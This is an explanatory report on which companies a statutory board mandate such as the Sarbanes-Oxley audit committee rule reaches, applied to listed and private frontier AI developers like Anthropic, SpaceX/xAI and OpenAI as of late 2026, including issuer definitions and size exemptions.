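# Which companies a statutory board mandate can reach: listed issuers and private frontier AI developers

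## Public and private companies, and where frontier AI developers stand

A statutory board mandate is a legal requirement on the composition, committees or powers of a company's board of directors. The best-known American example is in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act put independent directors in charge of the outside auditor, but only at companies with shares or other securities listed on a US stock exchange.

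A legislature could govern the release of AI models in the same way, by requiring independent safety committees at frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models using more computation than a legal threshold (commonly 10^26 arithmetic operations in US law). Any such law needs a coverage trigger, the fact about a company that brings it under the law. For the audit committee rule, the trigger is a stock exchange listing. Whether a listing would also work for AI depends partly on how many frontier developers are listed, and that number changed considerably during 2026.

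### Boards, independent directors and committees

A company's board of directors has final legal authority over its affairs. Shareholders usually elect the directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while executives run the business from day to day. Some directors are also executives. Independent directors are not executives and have no other ties to the company, such as consulting income or a close relative in management, that would compromise their judgment.

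The test of independence varies. Nasdaq, one of the two main US exchanges, rules out anyone who worked for the company in the past three years, or who received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, excluding board fees. Sarbanes-Oxley is stricter for audit committee members, who may accept no fees from the company except their pay as directors. Both tests concern a director's ties to the company and its management. Neither requires any knowledge of machine learning, and neither disqualifies a director merely for owning a lot of the company's stock, although such a director may gain personally from an early product release. A law on AI safety committees would probably need its own definition of independence.

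Boards do much of their work through committees, small groups of directors to whom the full board delegates a subject. A committee may have the power to make decisions or only to advise the board. The board can usually vote to abolish a committee the company chose to create, but not one the law requires. To have much effect, the law must also specify who may sit on the committee and what it decides. Otherwise, a company could comply by appointing a few directors friendly to management and having them meet once a year.

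The Sarbanes-Oxley rule requires every member of the audit committee to be independent and has the committee itself appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor. The committee must also have a channel for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees, and money to hire its own advisers. A safety committee designed the same way would consist of independent directors with authority over whether the company deploys a frontier model. It would presumably have a similar channel for staff to raise safety concerns and a budget for outside technical experts.

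A few AI developers have set up board-level risk oversight without a statute requiring it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies and found such oversight at only three. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored highest, at 90%. Under OpenAI's framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the company's processes, review decisions and demand reports, but the full board may reverse a decision. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scored 25%. Its board approved the safety policy and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but it had no dedicated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. In most of the twelve, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

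Those scores rate documents, which a company can amend, and they provide little evidence of how a committee behaves when a profitable release is at stake. An article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare raises doubts about this. It notes that OpenAI created its committee shortly after the first reports that it planned to become a for-profit public benefit corporation, and it argues that independent oversight committees have a record of being ineffective in some settings. It proposes following the model of independent US government agencies by protecting overseers from removal and changing their incentives. Sarbanes-Oxley did neither for audit committees, whose members still depend on whoever elects the board for their seats.

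### Many shareholders, registered securities, and a listing

In everyday use, a "public company" is one whose shares anybody can buy. The term covers several conditions that the law treats separately, and a board mandate may depend on one of them and not another.

A company can have a great many shareholders and still be private. US law requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to register its shares once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the legal test for wealthy or sophisticated investors. But employees who received their shares as pay do not count towards these limits, and a venture capital fund generally counts as one holder even if it pools money from hundreds of investors. A company that monitors its list of shareholders can therefore grow very large without having to register.

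Registration is a legal step that does not directly involve trading. The company files a statement about its business, finances and management with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, and must then publish regular reports. Most registered companies also list on an exchange, but some do not. For instance, a firm may have sold only bonds to the public, or its shares may trade through dealers instead.

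When a company lists on an exchange such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, the exchange admits its shares to trading and the company accepts the exchange's rules, including its rules about boards. Sarbanes-Oxley uses this arrangement by directing the SEC to make the exchanges refuse a listing to any company whose audit committee doesn't meet the Act's requirements. The penalty for non-compliance is expulsion from the exchange, which is a serious threat to a listed company but doesn't affect one that has never listed. The rule also doesn't reach a company whose shares trade only in Paris or Hong Kong, even though that company is public in the everyday sense.

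Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went from a confidential filing to a public listing within six months. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, which gave it the option of going public after the agency's review. It filed publicly on 26 October. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), there was no public market for its shares at that date, and it had applied to list them on Nasdaq. Trading began on 19 November. The Sarbanes-Oxley definition of "issuer" includes a company with a filed and pending registration statement, so it would have covered Anthropic from October, but the audit committee rule did not apply until the company was listed.

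### The frontier developers in December 2026

| Developer | Status | Details | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Listed | Nasdaq, since 1986 | December 2026 |
| Amazon | Listed | Nasdaq, since 1997 | December 2026 |
| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Listed | Nasdaq, since 2004, at first as Google | December 2026 |
| Meta | Listed | Nasdaq, since 2012, at first as Facebook | December 2026 |
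| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed | Nasdaq, since 12 June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Listed | Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 | December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private | Draft registration statement with the SEC since June 2026; expects to list in the first half of 2027 | December 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private | US company, founded 2024 | End of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Private | US company, founded 2025 | End of 2025 |
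| Mistral | Private | French company, founded 2023 | End of 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Private | Chinese company, founded 2023 | End of 2025 |
| Moonshot | Private | Chinese company, founded 2023 | End of 2025 |

The last five rows have an older date than the rest, so any of those companies could since have filed for a listing or agreed to be sold.

Most of the leading US frontier developers are now listed or part of a listed company, although writers on AI governance have often described frontier developers as mostly private. Google and Meta were listed long before they trained large models. The three best-known specialists, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were all private until June 2026. Anthropic now trades on Nasdaq in its own name and xAI as part of SpaceX, while OpenAI is still private.

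xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, never held a share offering of its own. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that SpaceX acquired xAI's parent company with effect from 2 February 2026, less than a year after xAI had itself taken over the owner of the social network X. When SpaceX began trading on 12 June, a date that Ruwitch (2026), in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, reported together with proceeds of some $75 billion, xAI came to the market as part of the group. A developer's status can thus change through a merger two steps removed from any stock exchange. Where in such a group a safety committee would sit is a separate problem, since the directors who answer to public shareholders are those of the parent.

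Anthropic's offering was larger still, raising $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that the shares sold at $83 and opened the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. By mid-afternoon they had fallen to about $95. Anthropic was also raising $26 billion, an amount few listed companies ever raise publicly, through a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors that included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia.

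A listing does not mean that outside shareholders control the board. Both AI developers that listed in 2026 are "controlled companies" in Nasdaq's sense, which broadly means that one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses such companies from several of its board rules. In a critical letter to SpaceX that June, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, pointed out that the company intended to use exemptions from having a majority of independent directors and from having fully independent committees for nominations and pay (CII, 2026). Controlled companies on Nasdaq must still have an audit committee, because Congress required it by statute. If a law left a safety committee requirement to the exchanges' own rulebooks, the controlled-company exemption might well apply to it, and at present both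 developers could use that exemption.

Control takes quite different forms at the two companies. At SpaceX, a class of shares with ten votes each elects a majority of the board, and Musk, the chief executive, holds enough of that class to choose those directors. A director could therefore pass every legal test of independence and still owe the seat to him. Such voting rights sometimes lapse after a fixed number of years, but SpaceX's have no time limit, which was one of CII's complaints.

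Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors, through a special class of shares with no economic value. The trust is designed to have trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the voting power for the remaining directors and for most other shareholder votes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which predates the listing, found that Anthropic was the only one of its twelve companies with a clear oversight body outside the board. The trust goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley on one point, because its trustees must have no financial stake in the company, as well as no job or fee from it. But Anthropic created the trust itself, and no law requires other developers to copy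 it.

### OpenAI's change of form

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended its "capped-profit" arrangement in October 2025, though some accounts still use the term. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, so that it could raise capital and offer staff a share in the proceeds, and it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

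The reorganisation of October 2025 removed the cap by turning the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, whose investors hold ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of those shares and kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) described the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit" and the reorganisation as paving the way for a stock market listing. Investors who buy shares on an exchange expect an ordinary claim on future profits, which the capped structure could not give them.

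A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form does not require a safety committee or any particular number of independent directors. Both public and private companies can adopt it, and examples include Anthropic, which is listed, and OpenAI, which is private.

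OpenAI is preparing to list and announced its confidential submission of a draft registration statement to the SEC on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic's. Submitting a draft does not register securities or list them on an exchange. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the listing had slipped to 2027 for reasons other than market conditions (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By 1 December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

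A private company can be as large as a listed one and can follow some of the same practices. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press in April, in remarks that ABC News carried, that OpenAI was already behaving with "the good hygiene of a public company", for example by measuring revenue as a listed firm would have to report it. She also said that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". OpenAI currently follows these practices voluntarily. A listing in 2027 would make many of them compulsory and would bring the company under the audit committee rule, even if nothing else about its structure changed.

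## Which companies Sarbanes-Oxley binds

Most duties in Sarbanes-Oxley fall on an "issuer". In general securities law the word means anyone who issues a security or proposes to, which would include a start-up selling shares to the founder's uncle. Sarbanes-Oxley narrows it. Section 2(a)(7), now part of the U.S. Code's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* chapter, keeps only those issuers that meet at least one of three conditions:

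- the issuer has securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs trading in securities and continuing reports to the SEC;
- section 15(d) of the same Act requires it to file reports; or
- it has filed a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933, which governs offerings of new securities, and the statement is still pending.

All three concern a company's dealings with investors and the SEC. Revenue, headcount and line of business do not affect whether a company is an issuer, so a small listed mining company is one, while a private AI developer worth a trillion dollars may not be.

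### The routes into SEC reporting

Listed companies register their securities under section 12(b) of the 1934 Act. The Act forbids brokers to trade a security on a national exchange unless the issuer has registered it there. The issuer applies to the exchange and sends copies to the SEC. Registration takes effect thirty days after the exchange certifies its approval, or sooner if the SEC agrees. Every company on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange is therefore an issuer under Sarbanes-Oxley.

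Under section 12(g), a company can become an issuer without listing its shares or wanting to become one. The U.S. Code applies the test on the last day of the company's financial year. A company that then has more than $10 million in assets, and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not wealthy or sophisticated investors, has 120 days to file for registration. Congress set these shareholder counts in 2012. Bondholders do not count toward them. Registration ends only after the company certifies that it has fewer than 300 holders, so a company that registered at 2,000 and then bought out half of them would still have to report.

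Section 15(d) covers companies that sell securities to the public, whether or not they list them. Once a registration statement for an offering takes effect, the company must file the same periodic reports as one registered under section 12. According to the U.S. Code, this duty is suspended automatically for any financial year that begins with fewer than 300 holders of record, except the year in which the statement took effect. It is also suspended while the company has securities registered under section 12, which carries its own reporting duty.

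The condition about pending registration statements extends Sarbanes-Oxley to companies preparing to go public. Anthropic met this condition for a few weeks before its listing. During those weeks, the Act barred it from making personal loans to its directors and executives and required its auditor to be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator the Act created.

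### Section 301 and the listed issuer

The audit committee rule in section 301 covers only listed issuers. Section 301 added subsection (m) to section 10A of the 1934 Act. Several paragraphs of that subsection are worded as if they applied to every issuer, requiring the audit committee of "each issuer" to appoint and oversee the auditor and every committee member to be independent. But in the U.S. Code these paragraphs only set the conditions for the listing ban in the subsection's first paragraph, so they do not bind an unlisted issuer.

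Section 2(a)(3) of Sarbanes-Oxley supports the narrow reading. If an issuer has no audit committee, the section treats the entire board as one. This provision would have little purpose if every issuer had to maintain an independent committee. An auditor needs the audit committee's approval before doing permitted non-audit work, such as tax advice. At an unlisted issuer without an audit committee, the full board, including executives, can give that approval.

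SEC staff took the same view within months of the Act. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), their answers to common questions, they wrote that the section 301 rules would not apply to companies traded on the over-the-counter bulletin board, a quotation service for unlisted shares. The SEC's 2003 release adopting the final rule, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, likewise describes the rule as a direction to the exchanges.

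That rule, Rule 10A-3, uses the term "listed issuers" throughout its current text, published as *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Listing any security triggers the rule, so a company with privately held shares and a bond listed in New York would normally need an independent audit committee. An unusual legal form does not generally exempt a company. If a listed partnership or limited liability company has no board, the rule applies to the board of its managing partner or managing member. A trust with no board is exempt only if it does nothing but passively hold assets for its investors.

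Besides the ban on fees, Rule 10A-3 has a second test of independence, under which a committee member may not be an "affiliated person" of the company or its subsidiaries. This broadly means someone who controls the company or is an executive of a business that does. A director who holds no more than 10% of any class of voting shares and is not an executive officer passes this test. A larger holding does not create a presumption of control, but a shareholder who does control the company cannot sit on its audit committee.

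The delisting process is fairly lenient. A company must promptly notify its exchange once an executive officer learns of a material breach, and the exchange must give the company a chance to fix the breach before delisting its shares. Exchanges may also let an audit committee member who loses independence for reasons outside the member's control stay on until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first.

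### The first year after listing

A newly listed company that was not already reporting to the SEC has a year to make its committee fully independent. At least one member must meet the independence tests when the registration statement takes effect, a majority must meet them within 90 days, and all must meet them within a year. In a 2024 order, the SEC described Nasdaq's version of the timetable in the same terms, with the first qualifying member required by the first day of trading.

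Both AI developers that listed in 2026 are still inside this first year. SpaceX's 90 days ended in September, and its year will end in June 2027. Anthropic may rely on a single independent member until about mid-February 2027 and needs a fully independent committee by November 2027.

The allowance relaxes only the independence requirement. The committee must have its full powers and funding from the first day of trading, and the company must disclose that it is using the exemption and whether this could weaken the committee. The delay probably does little harm to audits, which follow an annual cycle. Under the same timetable, a safety committee could have two executives and one independent director for its first 90 days, and a developer can release an important model in that time.

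### Hard cases

The table applies the definition and the audit committee rule to companies that are not straightforwardly public or private.

| Company | Issuer? | Bound by the audit committee rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 holders of record (none of them excluded from the count), no listing | Yes | No |
| Registered but unlisted bonds, in the year of registration | Yes | No |
| The same company a year later, with under 300 bondholders, reporting voluntarily | No | No |
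| Foreign company listed in New York | Yes | Yes, with adjustments |
| Wholly owned subsidiary with no securities of its own in public hands | No | Only through its parent |
| Confidential draft registration statement submitted | No | No |
| Registration statement publicly filed and pending, no listing yet | Yes | No |

The bond cases usually involve a company that is owned by a private equity fund and borrows by issuing high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is less creditworthy. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2004), a law firm that acts for many such companies, the company usually sells notes privately, then registers them with the SEC through an exchange of new notes for old. Registration makes it an issuer under section 15(d), at least until the end of that financial year. Afterwards its status depends on how many holders of record it has. There are often few,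 because institutions buy these bonds and hold them through a handful of banks and brokers. If the company's duty to report lapses because it has too few holders, it automatically ceases to be an issuer, as long as it has nothing registered under section 12 (Bess, Harter and colleagues, 2002).

Many of these companies keep reporting anyway because their bond contracts require it. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *Application of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to Voluntary Filers of Periodic Reports* (2003) defines voluntary filers as companies that report to the SEC only to honour debt covenants, to make their securities easier to resell or for other reasons of their own. SEC staff concluded that a voluntary filer is not an issuer, even though its annual report looks much like a public company's, because the definition covers only companies that the law requires to report. They also concluded that its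 chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its reports, because the SEC's certification rules apply to everyone who files them. A private AI developer that paid for data centres with registered bonds could end up in the same position, with executives certifying its accounts but no duty to have an independent director.

A foreign company that lists in New York registers under section 12(b), and the audit committee rule applies to it. The SEC adjusted the rule for countries that organise boards differently. Where a company has two boards, as large German companies do, the supervisory board counts as the board of directors. Employees may sit on the committee if home-country law or a collective agreement gives them seats, provided that they are not executive officers. A company does not need the committee if its home law provides for a separate board of auditors or for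 statutory auditors, as has long been common in Japan. Management may not elect these auditors, no executive may be one of them, and they must oversee the outside accounting firm as far as local law permits. The SEC could make these allowances because other countries had established ways of supervising auditors. A regulator applying a safety committee law would have few foreign equivalents to accept instead.

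A wholly owned subsidiary with no registered securities or pending registration statement of its own is not an issuer, however large. Google DeepMind has no separate duty to form an audit committee, because Alphabet's committee oversees the accounts of the whole group. Rule 10A-3 also bars that committee's members from accepting fees from either the parent or its subsidiaries.

If the parent already has common shares listed under the rule, a subsidiary can list bonds or ordinary preferred shares without its own audit committee, but it needs one if it lists common shares. According to an article on the legal publishing site Mondaq, a US subsidiary keeps this exemption even when its foreign parent relies on a board of auditors, so neither company has an American-style audit committee.

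Whether Sarbanes-Oxley covers OpenAI depends on whether the company has "filed" a registration statement. The SEC has had a draft of OpenAI's statement since June 2026, and section 2(a)(7) of Sarbanes-Oxley covers a company that "files or has filed" one. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), staff guidance for companies of any size, repeatedly distinguishes submitting a draft from filing. Nobody has to sign the draft, and the registration fee is not yet due because the 1933 Act charges it at the time of filing. Submitting a draft also doesn't lift that Act's ban on offering securities before a company has filed. The SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2017) gives the same answers for emerging growth companies, a category of smaller companies new to the market.

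Neither set of answers mentions Sarbanes-Oxley, and both give staff views, which do not bind the Commission. But section 2(a)(7) refers to the same document under the same 1933 Act, and it would be odd if a company had filed it for one purpose but not the other. An article on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, says directly that a confidential submission does not subject an emerging growth company to Sarbanes-Oxley. The reasoning does not depend on the company's size, so OpenAI's draft almost certainly does not make it an issuer.

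It will become an issuer on the day it files publicly, which must be at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings at which management presents the shares to investors. A company can list soon after becoming an issuer. Anthropic spent nearly five months with a confidential draft, outside the Act, and then 24 days as an unlisted issuer. A safety law that used the Sarbanes-Oxley definition would therefore cover a developer that goes public in the normal way only a few weeks earlier than a law limited to listed companies. Larger companies currently submit confidential drafts under a staff policy. The INVEST Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would open confidential submissions to all issuers, according to Business Law Today's *House Passes Bipartisan Capital Formation Package*.

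### Provisions that reach private companies

The audit committee rule in Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply to private companies, but other parts of the Act apply to any company or person.

Section 802 made it a crime to destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The offence covers "any matter" within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency, and a person can commit it in contemplation of an investigation that has not yet begun. One defendant, John Yates, was a Florida fisherman whose crew threw undersized fish overboard after an inspector had measured them. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction, ruling that a fish is not an object used to record information. His lack of any connection with the securities markets did not matter. The offence would therefore apply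 to staff at a private AI developer who deleted safety test results to impede a federal inquiry, just as it would to staff at a listed company.

Another part of section 802 requires accountants to keep their working papers for five years, but only for audits of certain issuers. Congress put this narrow rule and the broad first offence in the same section, so the breadth of the first offence was probably deliberate.

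Section 1107 applies whether the employer is a listed company, a private company or an individual. Anyone who intentionally retaliates against a person for giving truthful information to a law enforcement officer, including by interfering with that person's job, can face up to ten years in prison. The information must concern a possible federal crime and go to a federal officer, so a researcher who warns a journalist or a director about a dangerous model is not protected. Only prosecutors can enforce the section, so the employee cannot sue under it.

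The right to sue comes from section 806, which protects employees who report suspected fraud, including to a supervisor. It applies to companies with securities registered under section 12 or a duty to report under section 15(d). Unlike section 2(a)(7), it does not mention pending registration statements. But it also forbids retaliation by any "contractor" or "subcontractor" of such a company, and the Supreme Court decided whose employees that protects in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014).

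The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that section 806 protects employees of a public company's private contractors as well as the public company's own employees. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, who brought the case, had worked for private companies in the Fidelity group that managed mutual funds. The funds reported to the SEC but, as is normal in that industry, had no employees. Lawson said she had suffered retaliation for questioning how the managers accounted for costs, and Zang said he had lost his job for pointing out errors in a draft registration statement. The Supreme Court's decision reversed an appeals court, which had held that section 806 protected only employees of public companies.

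Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion relied on the statute's wording and on the history of Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers had been well placed to notice the fraud. The narrower reading would have left mutual funds with almost no protected whistleblowers. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the majority's reading could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company. The majority thought such cases unlikely and left open how closely the complaint must relate to the contractor's work for the public company. Some lower courts have since read the decision narrowly. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the claim of a private firm's employee who said the firm had overbilled its listed client. The court held that the claim failed because the alleged fraud was not by the client against its own shareholders.

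After *Lawson*, an employee of a private AI developer that works under contract for a listed company may have a retaliation claim if they reported something like a fraud on the listed company's shareholders. A report that a model is unsafe would not normally qualify. None of the provisions on evidence, informants or contractors regulates who sits on a private company's board.

### Why Congress tied board rules to public securities

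The scandals that prompted the Act happened at listed companies. Enron traded on the New York Stock Exchange and WorldCom on Nasdaq, and both had audit committees. In July 2002 a Senate subcommittee that had investigated Enron's board reported that one audit committee member, the British politician Lord Wakeham, had been receiving $6,000 a month from Enron for consulting, on top of his director's pay. Section 301 bans audit committee members from taking such fees. The subcommittee addressed its recommendations to publicly traded companies, the SEC and the exchanges. The exchanges already had rules on audit committees, which Congress could order them to tighten.

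The Act's stated purpose, in its long title, is to protect investors by making corporate disclosures under the securities laws more accurate and reliable. Section 101 created a regulator to oversee the audits of companies "subject to the securities laws", to protect investors and the public interest in accurate audit reports. In its report, the Senate Banking Committee likewise presented the bill as a way to fix weaknesses in the capital markets. A shareholder with a few hundred shares cannot inspect a company's books and has to trust the published accounts. Venture capital funds and wealthy individuals considering a stake in a private company can usually negotiate for information or a board seat, or decline to invest.

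The criminal sections had a different purpose. Existing law applied more clearly to people who persuaded others to destroy evidence than to people who destroyed it alone, and the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to close that gap for everyone. Limiting the sections to issuers would have defeated that purpose, because Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose staff shredded Enron documents, was a private partnership.

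Congress does not seem to have debated at any length whether very large private companies should have independent audit committees. It applied the new duties to companies already subject to the securities laws, where the SEC and the exchanges could enforce them without a new enforcement system. It did consider the risk that the new audit standards would spread beyond those companies. Section 209 directs state regulators to decide for themselves which standards should apply to accounting firms that do not audit issuers, taking into account the size and nature of the firms' clients, and not to presume that the federal standards suit small and medium-sized firms.

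## Exemptions for smaller companies and what they did

Rule 10A-3, the audit committee rule, has no general exemption for small companies. A listed company worth $20 million needs an independent committee just as Microsoft does. The rule only gave small companies extra time to comply, until July 2005.

Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404, does have size exemptions. It covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments. Section 404(a) requires the management of every public company, whatever its size, to assess these controls each year and publish its conclusion, although a newly public company can wait until its second annual report. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to test the controls as well and publish an opinion on them. Congress and the SEC have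 waived this auditor attestation for more than half of the companies that file annual reports on the SEC's domestic forms.

### The size classes in force

The waivers depend mainly on public float, the market value of the common shares not held by affiliates such as a controlling founder. A company measures its float once a year, using the share price on the last business day of its second financial quarter. The table gives the tests in force in December 2026, as they appear in the SEC's proposal to replace them, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

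| Class | Test | Auditor attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer | Float of $700 million or more | Required |
| Accelerated filer | Float of $75 million to under $700 million, and revenue of $100 million or more | Required, unless the company is also an emerging growth company |
| Non-accelerated filer, by float | Float under $75 million | Waived |
| Non-accelerated filer, by revenue | Revenue under $100 million, and float under $700 million | Waived |
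| Emerging growth company | Revenue under $1.235 billion, for about five years after the first public sale of shares | Waived |

A company enters either accelerated class only after twelve months of SEC reporting and one annual report. The float threshold for leaving a class is lower than the threshold for entering it, at $560 million for the large accelerated class and $60 million for the accelerated class. This gap stops companies near a threshold from changing class every year.

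In September 2002, weeks after Sarbanes-Oxley passed, the SEC created a class of "accelerated filers", using a $75 million line, to make larger companies file their reports sooner. It then used the same line to decide which companies had to comply with section 404 first. Companies above the line started in 2004, while the SEC postponed the duty several times for those below. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress added section 404(c), which permanently exempts from attestation any company that is neither an accelerated nor a large accelerated filer. Congress left both terms for the SEC to define, so the agency can change who is exempt by changing the definitions.

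The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 created emerging growth company status to make going public easier. A company loses the status early if its revenue reaches a cap, if it issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years, or if it becomes a large accelerated filer. The revenue cap started at $1 billion. The SEC adjusts it for inflation every five years, most recently in 2022.

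The SEC added the low-revenue exemption in 2020. It was thinking of companies such as biotechnology firms, which can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars years before they sell a product. The SEC reasoned that these companies must pay for attestation out of money raised for research, and that investors value them more on their prospects than on their current accounts. It accepted that weak controls and corrected accounts might become more common among them.

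Float measures the value of the shares that outside investors hold, which can differ greatly from the size of the business. If a founding family owns 97% of a $2 billion company, the float is $60 million and the auditor does not have to attest. A company that has sold only bonds to the public has no float, so it stays exempt however large it grows.

In 2024, 5,971 companies filed annual reports on the SEC's domestic forms. By the SEC's count, large accelerated filers made up 35% of these companies and accounted for almost 99% of the total float. About 54% of the companies were exempt from attestation, across all exempt classes, and they accounted for less than 1% of the float.

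### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to keep only two main classes of filer. A large accelerated filer would need a float of at least $2 billion in two consecutive years and at least five years of SEC reporting. Every other company would be a non-accelerated filer, exempt from attestation. The exempt group would grow to about 81% of companies, which together account for 6.5% of total float. The SEC noted that it had not changed the $700 million threshold since 2005. Inflation alone would have raised it to $1.15 billion, and growth in line with the S&P 500 share index would have raised it to $3.85 billion. The SEC chose $2 billion so that the top class would include close to 95% of the market by value, as it did originally.

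The SEC took comments until 20 July 2026, and the plan was still a proposal at the end of October. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objected to its scale. He counted about 1,600 companies that would no longer need attestation, 58% of those that now provide it (Georgiev 2026).

Companies of any size would be exempt until they had reported for five years. Georgiev gives the example of GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker that separated from General Electric. It has 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion, and its auditor already attests to its controls, but it would become exempt because it has not reported under its own name for five years.

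SpaceX and Anthropic would benefit in the same way. Assuming both use calendar-year accounts, the current rules require their auditors to attest for the first time in the annual reports for 2027, due in early 2028. The proposal would delay the first attestation to the reports for 2031, due in early 2032.

The SEC's proposal would also widen the exemption from a federal board mandate. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, exchanges have had to set independence standards for the directors who decide executives' pay. Unlike the audit committee rule, this one exempts "smaller reporting companies", currently those with a public float under $250 million, or with revenue under $100 million and a float under $700 million. The SEC would replace that class with non-accelerated filers, which would expand the exemption as a side effect of simplifying disclosure. Its only proposed change to the audit committee rule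 is to delete an expired compliance date. A legislature that wanted a stable exemption from a safety committee law would do better to write the test into the law itself than to borrow a class that a regulator maintains for other purposes.

A separate bill in Congress, H.R. 3323, the *Helping Startups Continue To Grow Act* (2025), would let more companies qualify as emerging growth companies and keep that status longer. It would raise the revenue cap to $3 billion, extend the status from five years to ten, and let a company keep it after becoming a large accelerated filer. An AI developer with a valuation in the tens of billions and little revenue could then list and go without attestation for a decade. A House committee approved the bill in June 2025, but in September 2026 the tracking site PolicySoup still showed it waiting for a vote of the full House. It will lapse when the current Congress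 ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### The case for relief

Supporters of the exemptions argue that attestation is largely a fixed cost. An auditor has to learn a company's systems, test them and document the results, and this work does not shrink in proportion to the company's size.

The postponement for companies with a float below $75 million created a natural experiment. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Peter Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of that threshold. A company with a float of $80 million had to comply in 2004, while a similar company with $70 million did not, so any difference that then emerged between the two groups was probably due to section 404. Iliev found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but imposed substantial costs, and that on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

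That result concerns the most expensive years of section 404. It also covers both parts of the section, because smaller US companies did not yet have to produce management's own assessment either. In 2007 the audit regulator issued a new standard that removed some required procedures, and SEC staff found that compliance costs fell significantly afterwards.

More recent figures come from *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report to Congress by its investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Auditors rarely bill separately for attestation, so GAO measured how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. In a sample of 98 such companies, fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. They had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run. They rose by a further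 $47,000 the year after, then levelled off.

GAO also ran a regression on 96 of these companies to separate the effect of losing the exemption from the effect of growth, since larger companies pay higher fees. At a given level of revenue, non-exempt companies paid 19% more than exempt ones, though GAO warns that the sample does not represent all public companies. The increase is still much smaller than in the early years. In another study GAO reviewed, fees rose by more than 50% at companies that became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007, against about 8% at companies already subject to it.

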